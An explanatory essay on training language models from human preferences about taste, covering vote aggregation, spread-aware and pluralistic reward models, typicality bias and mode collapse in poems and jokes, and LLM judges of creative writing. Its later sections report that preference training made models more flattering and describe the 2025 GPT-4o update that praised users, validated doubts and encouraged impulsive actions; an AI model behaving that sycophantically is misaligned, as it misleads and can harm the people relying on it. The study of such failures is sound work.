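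For 85 of the 107 questions (79 percent), a majority accepted at least two answers. A method that keeps only the winner would discard the other acceptable answers. In one case, all three people accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two of them also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose can create a single winner, which developers then treat as a finding.

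The 79 percent is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65 percent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of questions would still have had at least two answers that a majority accepted. The study therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that they agree about which ones. The winners are also uncertain, because 44 questions had a tie for the top answer that a rule had to break.

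A reward model may give the second-best joke almost the same score as the best. The trained model largely stops telling that joke only when a low β turns the small gap in scores into a large difference in output. But a forced choice doesn't record how much people like each joke, and no later step can recover that information. If everyone enjoys both jokes and 55 percent slightly prefer the pun, the votes look the same as if two camps each hated the other's joke. A model that tells mostly puns does little harm in the first case but annoys nearly half of its audience in the second. Asking raters whether each joke is funny enough to tell, as well as which is funnier, would separate the two cases.

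### Soft labels

The simplest remedy for majority labels is to train on the share of votes, called a soft label. For the two jokes, the target is 0.55 instead of 1, and the fitted gap returns to 0.20. Soft labels don't change the effect of a low β afterward, so 88 percent of the model's jokes are still puns.

Soft labels require several votes per comparison, and a few votes give only a rough estimate of the share of raters who prefer one item. With four raters, a true share of 55 percent will appear as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, with a typical error of 25 points. These errors partly cancel out over many similar comparisons.

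*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on four datasets with divided votes. The table shows the results for reward models based on a small Llama model and trained on one of the datasets, MultiPref. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model picked the preferred answer. The last column is the average squared error of the model's predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted 50 percent would score 0.25.

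| Reward model | Accuracy, RewardBench | Accuracy, PPE-P | Probability error, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |

The reward model trained on majority labels was more accurate than the one trained on soft labels on one benchmark and less accurate on the other. Its probabilities on PPE-P were worse than always predicting 50 percent, as we would expect if it had learned to treat divided votes as clear wins.

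Studies of other tasks also give mixed results. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, a model trained on soft labels found 71 percent of the cases on which raters disagreed most, compared with 61 percent for majority labels, though the training objective also changed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that models trained on soft labels for sexism in Arabic comments were only slightly better than a simple word-based method at recognizing which comments divided people.

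### Reward models with a spread

With soft labels, an ordinary reward model still has only one way to represent disagreement, which is to move two scores closer together. Some newer reward models predict how much opinions of each output vary as well as its average appeal. If joke y has mean r(y) and spread s(y), and opinions follow a bell curve, the chance that a rater prefers joke 1 to joke 2 is

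P(1 beats 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

Comparisons alone can't determine these means and spreads. Doubling every mean and spread leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so a dataset of comparisons can't show whether opinions differ a little about similar jokes or a lot about very different ones. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding reference labels, which they call anchors, to the training data. Each output gets one label for whether it clears a low standard of quality and another for whether it clears a high one. These anchors are different from the numbers that pull raters' judgments toward themselves.

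Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high one is 1. A mild joke clears the low standard for 84 percent of people and the high one for 16 percent, which implies a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. A divisive joke clears the low standard for 60 percent and the high one for 40 percent, which implies the same mean but a spread of about 2. In a direct comparison, each joke would get half the votes, and an ordinary reward model would give them equal scores.

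With anchors from the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy was nearly nine points higher on RewardBench than with soft labels alone, but about one point lower on PPE-P. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues trained a language model on the reward. Its text soon got worse when the reward came from ordinary models with majority labels or spread models without anchors, but remained stable when the spread models had anchors. They judged the text with another reward model, not with people. The extra labels cost relatively little because AI systems supplied them, and using half of them worked nearly as well as using all. However, the predicted spread therefore partly reflects an AI system's scores rather than differences between people.

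Developers also have to decide how the reward should treat the spread of opinions. Fang and colleagues got the best results by rewarding a low point in the distribution instead of the mean. This favors outputs with little uncertainty. For humor, it would also be a choice about taste. If the reward is the level that 90 percent of opinions exceed, the mild joke scores about −0.1 and the divisive one −2.0. If it is the level that only 10 percent exceed, the mild joke scores 1.1 and the divisive one 3.0. A company that wants to avoid complaints would choose the first reward, and a comedy writer might well choose the second.

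*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that gives a separate probability to each point on a rating scale. Its predictions can have two peaks, so unlike a bell curve, they can represent an audience that mostly loves or hates a work. One version also needs some outputs to be labeled "good," "normal" or "bad." The model's accuracy at picking preferred outputs on standard benchmarks was 2.9 to 7.4 percent higher than that of earlier reward models, but this doesn't show that its two peaks correspond to two real groups of people.

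### Several reward models

Developers can also train a separate reward for each taste. They can divide raters by age or country, or group them by how they voted. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object that people with the same background can still disagree sharply and small groups may provide too little data.

Their alternative doesn't require knowing who the raters are. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, so that the total weight of the models that score one output above another matches its share of the votes. For the two jokes, one reward model could score puns higher and have a weight of 0.55, while another scores one-liners higher and has a weight of 0.45. The developer trains a language model on each reward, then lets users choose which language model to use, shows answers from both, or picks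 one at random according to the weights.

On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model could if it always picked one side. Such a model is easy to beat when votes split 55 to 45, because its squared error is at least 0.45², or 0.20. An ordinary reward model can assign a probability of 55 percent and have no error. The main benefit of using several reward models is that each can represent a coherent taste, so the developer doesn't have to train one model on a compromise.

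Without records of who cast each vote, though, nobody can be sure that these tastes belong to real people. If 55 percent prefer puns to one-liners and 55 percent prefer clean jokes to rude ones, the totals don't show whether the same people make up both majorities. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many mixtures of tastes would produce the same votes. Each added reward model also requires more computing, because it needs its own training run and so does every language model trained on it.

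### Rewards for one person

In principle, learning each person's taste could give everyone the joke they prefer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how close current methods come to this. Two years after the PRISM ratings, 530 of the original participants returned to compare four models based on Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the generic model, and the second received a written description of the participant. The third had learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth had learned from the same ratings but also had a set of numbers representing the individual participant.

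Participants preferred the first reply from the personal model in 31.8 percent of trials, from the pooled model in 28.5 percent, from the generic model in 22.0 percent and from the model with the description in 17.7 percent. After longer conversations, they rated the personal model only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. They rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than the generic one, so most of the gain came from learning what people liked in general.

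Some of that gain came from length, since both trained models wrote longer replies than the generic one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its lead over the generic one, but the personal model kept a significant advantage. Training also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, which participants rewarded in the short term.

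The conversations were about topics such as values, controversies and emotional well-being, not jokes or stories. Personal rewards may help more where private taste is stronger, as it was for the Viennese students judging abstract paintings, but they may also need more data than PRISM's roughly 46 ratings per participant. For *TIGER* (2026), a system that suggests research ideas suited to a particular researcher's taste, two doctoral students each rated 2,000 ideas. At half a minute per idea, that is about 17 hours each.

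Existing vote records are a poor substitute for new human judgments. The dataset compiled by Spangher and colleagues includes 76 million votes on jokes, but their preference model combines personal taste and noise in a single residual term. Simulated raters aren't yet a good substitute either. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and actual conversations, it named that person's favorite model 40 percent of the time, while guessing would get 25 percent. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given on the same occasion, agreed on the favorite 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models may do better.

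## What models learn from preferences about taste

Even a reward model that predicted every vote correctly would pass on the raters' habits along with their taste. One such habit, a preference for familiar text, may matter a great deal in humor and fiction.

### Typicality bias

Models trained on human preferences often settle on one joke, a narrowing known as mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. They attribute the collapse to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text at equal quality. Without this bias, two equally funny jokes would earn the same reward, and training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model should leave their relative frequency unchanged.

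Their model adds this tendency to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the output's real quality, and π_ref is again the starting model's probability for it. A model trained on huge amounts of text gives high probabilities to typical sentences, so π_ref serves as a measure of typicality. The weight α is how much raters reward typicality. The term ε(x) is the same for every answer to a request, so it doesn't affect which answer raters prefer.

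In the formula for the trained model's output, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), where β is the penalty's weight, the new reward adds a factor of e^((α/β) ln π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β).

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and training exaggerates whatever the starting model already favored. Two equally good jokes have the same last factor, so only the exponent changes their relative odds. Suppose the starting model tells one joke twice as often as the other. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, training raises the odds from 2:1 to about 3:1. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the odds rise to 104:1. This doesn't require a divided audience, unlike the loss of the less popular joke when votes split 55 to 45.

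The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the answer more predictable to a base model (one trained only to predict text) was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other would be rated more helpful about 59 percent of the time.

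The estimate is solid as a correlation, but it can't be used directly in the formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a text of n tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.57/n on the total. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the exponent at β = 0.1 is therefore 1.29, and the odds rise from 2:1 to 2.4:1 instead of 104:1. The bias could still be strong between texts whose averages differ more. If one story's average is 0.4 higher than another's, its reward is 0.23 higher, and training at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about ten.

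The raters judged helpfulness, not humor or beauty, and they may also have been rewarding clarity, which can differ between equally correct answers. A clear answer may be both more predictable and more useful, in which case part of α reflects quality. The researchers also checked whether five base models assigned higher probability to the preferred answers in four datasets. The models did so 52 to 62 percent of the time, but this check didn't match the answers on correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 rather than people made the judgments.

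Verbalized sampling is a way to avoid mode collapse. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. People rated how much the two outputs in each pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of several | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

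For jokes, asking for a list brought nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once. Models must still be able to produce less typical jokes after training, since users can get them by rewording the prompt. But this doesn't show that raters' preferences made those jokes less common.

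### Sameness in machine poetry

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) gives an idea of how far the narrowing goes. The study collected 1.1 million poems from 16 openly available models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. It used 19 models to write the requests so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing. When asked for a haiku about incarceration, two models began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine."

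Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. Other habits appeared in only one family of models. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 percent. Mistral's Ministral models opened one poem in six with "in twilight's hush."

The models could rhyme more widely than they usually did. Even the model with the fewest rhymes rhymed nearly 3,800 different words. But the most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50 percent of the rhymes in each model's poems, compared with 12 percent in a collection of 1,442 poems by people. Some of that difference is probably because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare rhymes, so its top 1 percent includes more pairs. The human poems were also published work, and they weren't matched to the models' poems in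 form or subject.

Matthews and Hamilton tested only models that had finished their training, so their results can't show which part of it made the poems alike. Preference training may be the cause, but so may supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers. Most models go through this stage after learning to predict text and before learning from preferences. If the examples are alike, the model's answers will be too, whatever raters like. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used for one open model's later training.

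*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared models trained in the same three stages. One had lost most of its variety by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so little was left for preference training to remove. Another still had some variety at that point, but preference training then cut it sharply. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning could make output either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. These results suggest that typicality bias is one of several causes of lost variety, and its share probably differs from model to model.

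### When the model is also the judge

Developers increasingly use language models to judge stories, including stories by related models. If training makes a model prefer predictable writing as well as produce it, a judge trained this way would mark down any writer that became more original. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

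The researchers measured how predictable the stories were by using the other family's base model to compute their average surprisal per token. They also gave each judge a simple competence test: choosing between a story and the same words in random order.

| Model and stage | Change in surprise from the base model's stories | Chose the intact story as "more creative" | Chose the intact story as "better" |
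|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | – | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after fine-tuning | −9.2% | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | −7.0% | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | – | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after fine-tuning | −24.9% | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | −24.0% | 40% | 98% |

Training made the writing more predictable, but nearly all of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training slightly reversed it, which is some evidence against the view that raters' preferences are the main cause. However, when predictability was measured with each model family's own trained model, the stories became even more predictable after preference training. Preference training therefore seems to have moved the stories toward a family style rather than toward writing that is predictable to any reader.

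Training hardly changed the judges' taste. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge was even one percentage point more likely than its base model to choose the more predictable one. The estimate is imprecise because the study used only ten story prompts, and a rise of about five points remains possible on the most unequal pairs. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so the study can't distinguish a preference for less predictable stories from a preference for stories from later stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore claim only that they didn't find the feared drift toward predictable stories.

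After training, the judge models no longer gave useful answers when asked which text was more creative. Most chose whichever text came first. The fine-tuned Zephyr model instead chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it had learned to treat "creative" as "unusual." Larger models may not have this problem, but anyone can run the same check before trusting a model's creativity scores.

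A follow-up experiment tried but failed to produce stories that differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for a story with a probability under 10 percent, much as verbalized sampling does, left the stories about as predictable as before. Making the model choose words more randomly made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable one in six. Eight pairs prove little, but they show how a preference for typical text can be a preference for coherent text. An estimate of typicality bias that doesn't control for coherence will include both preferences.

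### Reward models and creative writing

Developers can use raters' preferences only if a reward model learns to recognize what raters reward. *Beyond Correctness* tests this with *WritingPreferenceBench*, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Each pair consists of a preferred text and a rejected one. Twenty language models wrote the texts, a filter removed those with serious errors, and eleven raters with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3.

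The paper contrasts the 52.7 percent average of ordinary reward models, which output only a score, with 81.8 percent for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The second figure is the English-only score of the best of three such models, not an average.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
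| Skywork-Llama-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The reasoning models averaged 64.6 percent across both languages. In English, the best ordinary model did as well as the second-best reasoning model. Reasoning didn't reliably help general-purpose language models either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 percent in English and Claude Opus 4 scored 61.0, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7. The table suggests that RM-R1-Qwen-7B had learned something useful, but not that its reasoning was the cause.

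The table may also contain an error. AceMath-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, and Skywork-Gemma-27B, a general model almost four times as large, have the same English results to a tenth of a percentage point in seven of the eight genres. Such different models are unlikely to match so closely by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Leaving one out would raise the ordinary models' average only to 53.5 percent.

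The differences between genres are smaller than they look, because some scores appear to rest on very few pairs. According to the paper, AceMath-7B's scores ranged from 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry to 61.5 percent on Chinese role-playing. Two correct answers out of 11 would give 18.2 percent, and most of the other Chinese poetry scores also fit 11 pairs. The "funny" genre, which is largely fan fiction, internet slang and subculture humor, had many more pairs. On its English pairs, the ordinary models scored 52 to 65 percent and RM-R1-Qwen-7B scored 73 percent.

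*WritingPreferenceBench* is meant to isolate taste by matching the texts in each pair for length, but its own figures cast doubt on the matching. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts have a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones. If the texts in each pair were about equally long, both groups would vary by about the same amount. Instead, the difference in length within pairs must have a standard deviation of at least about 1,200 (1,802 − 593). Some reward models may therefore have gained or lost points because they score longer or shorter texts higher.

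The benchmark includes only pairs for which at least two of three raters favored the same text, with a gap of at least one point. This rule removes many pairs on which tastes differ, so the benchmark covers the easier part of the problem, which makes low scores on it more discouraging. The remaining preferences may still not be widely shared. If three raters scored at random, at least two would favor the same text in about 63 percent of pairs, though fewer pairs would also meet the gap requirement.

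The raters' training matters even more. Their instructions reserved the top score for creative work and gave a 2 to competent but predictable text. Ordinary raters seem to favor predictable text. A reward model that had learned this typicality bias from ordinary preference data would do badly on this benchmark, and might even score below 50 percent. At least one ordinary model did, choosing the preferred text in only 34 percent of English fiction pairs. That is too low for guessing, so the model must have been favoring something these raters disliked. The paper concludes that current methods mainly learn to detect errors. It is also possible that they learn a taste different from that of trained critics.

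Other evidence on the two types of reward model is mixed. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle differing preferences, an ordinary model scored 67.7 percent on writing, while one that produces a written verdict scored 62.4 percent. The researchers suggest that differences in formatting and phrasing may distract the second type when texts are long.

A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs may also be a poor guide to how well it works in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained judges on votes for Reddit stories and used them to train writing models. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the writing models did better when trained by judges that answered directly. The model that scored their stories came from the same family as the judges and also answered directly, so its scores may have been biased toward writing models trained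 by direct-answering judges. The writing models' styles converged under both types of judge.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

The problem persists in more recent models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 263 pairs sampled from *WritingPreferenceBench*, showing each pair in both orders. The last column of the table estimates each judge's accuracy on pairs where it chose the same text both times, assuming every answer was valid.

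| Judge | Accuracy | Changed its choice when the order changed | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
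| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly chose by position but was often right when it didn't. Kimi-K2.6 chose consistently, but its preferences differed from the raters'. A developer could improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by keeping only the answers that stay the same when the options are reordered, but this would do little for Kimi-K2.6. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by nearly five points and barely changed the other judges' accuracy.

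With 263 pairs, each accuracy figure could be off by about six points, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among the eight and may do better.

### What written criteria leave out

Written criteria help judges so little perhaps because part of taste can't be written down. Spangher and colleagues estimated how large that part is using CreativePreferences, their collection of 317 million judgments. Its 42 tasks include predicting which stories readers will upvote and which jokes will win prizes.

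Besides comparing written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, with a full model that also learned directly from the texts, the researchers tested predictors that used only programs, which can count things such as paragraphs or verbs. The full model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They measured each predictor's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that criteria can express is

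(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

Eight criteria predicted upvotes on stories in Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with an AUC of 0.607, and 144 criteria reached 0.665. The researchers estimated that a longer search would have raised this only to 0.668. The full model reached 0.792. Since chance is 0.5, the 144 criteria accounted for 57 percent of the full model's improvement over chance (0.165 of 0.292).

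That percentage depends on how much of the full model's success reflects the stories themselves. The researchers looked for misleading clues, such as a type of prompt that attracts both first-person stories and more votes. As they removed the influence of more of these clues, the full model's AUC fell toward about 0.73. If 0.73 is the right figure, criteria express about 72 percent, which leaves a much smaller gap.

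How people chose the stories also mattered. For best-of lists, criteria predicted the selected stories as accurately as the full model did. Perhaps editors apply standards they can explain, whereas votes also reflect what a community enjoys at the time. Across 28 tasks, the gap between the criteria and the full model tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. Spangher and colleagues see this as a sign of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares but can't fully state. Alternatively, large votes may be more open to fashion and early luck.

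Jokes were easier to describe than the researchers expected. For upvotes in Reddit's Jokes forum, criteria accounted for about 85 percent of the preference that could be predicted. One of the two strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which is a standard account of how jokes work. The other, "virality/shareability," hardly explains anything, because a language model that judges whether a joke will spread is predicting the vote rather than identifying what makes the joke funny. It would be useful to know how far the 85 percent falls without such criteria. Across the humor tasks, programs captured only about a third of what the criteria could.

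To find out what the criteria missed, two people looked at texts that scored much higher with the full model than on the criteria. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty, so some of what the criteria missed can be put into words. Novelty depends on what else readers have seen. A judge that reads one story at a time can't detect that the same twist appeared in 50 others that month, while a model trained on the whole forum might. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing context rather than tacit taste.

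Spangher and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that AI may never surpass people in fields such as creative writing. Their full model is a small AI system that learned from people's choices much of what the criteria had missed. The gap shows a limit of written instructions rather than of what a model can learn from examples.

That limit matters because many developers now train models on scores for written criteria. When the criteria-based predictor and the full model picked different stories as the best answer to a prompt, readers' favorite matched the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the other. On machine-written stories, the criteria favored rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A writing model trained on the criteria would presumably drift toward eventful stories with a lot of dialogue, but the researchers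 didn't train one.

### Engagement and approval as rewards

Developers can also use users' behavior in place of raters' judgments. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, a company that runs a chatbot app, used signs of engagement in users' conversations to label the chatbot's replies automatically, then trained a reward model on the labels. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70 percent longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30 percent.

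The chatbot was based on GPT-J, a small model from 2021, and the reward was used only to choose among its drafts. A current model trained directly on such a reward might change much more. The rise in returning users suggests that the longer conversations reflected enjoyment more than frustration, but people could also have returned out of habit, and the experiment didn't establish whether they were glad to have spent the extra time.

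User approval can also mislead developers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

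Someone who asks for an opinion of their short story and is told it is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. The vote shows that they liked the reply, but not whether the story was good or the criticism sound. OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model looked fine, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of its release checks tested specifically for flattery. Adding more users to the small test would probably not have helped, because they would have given the same kind of approval that the model had learned to get.
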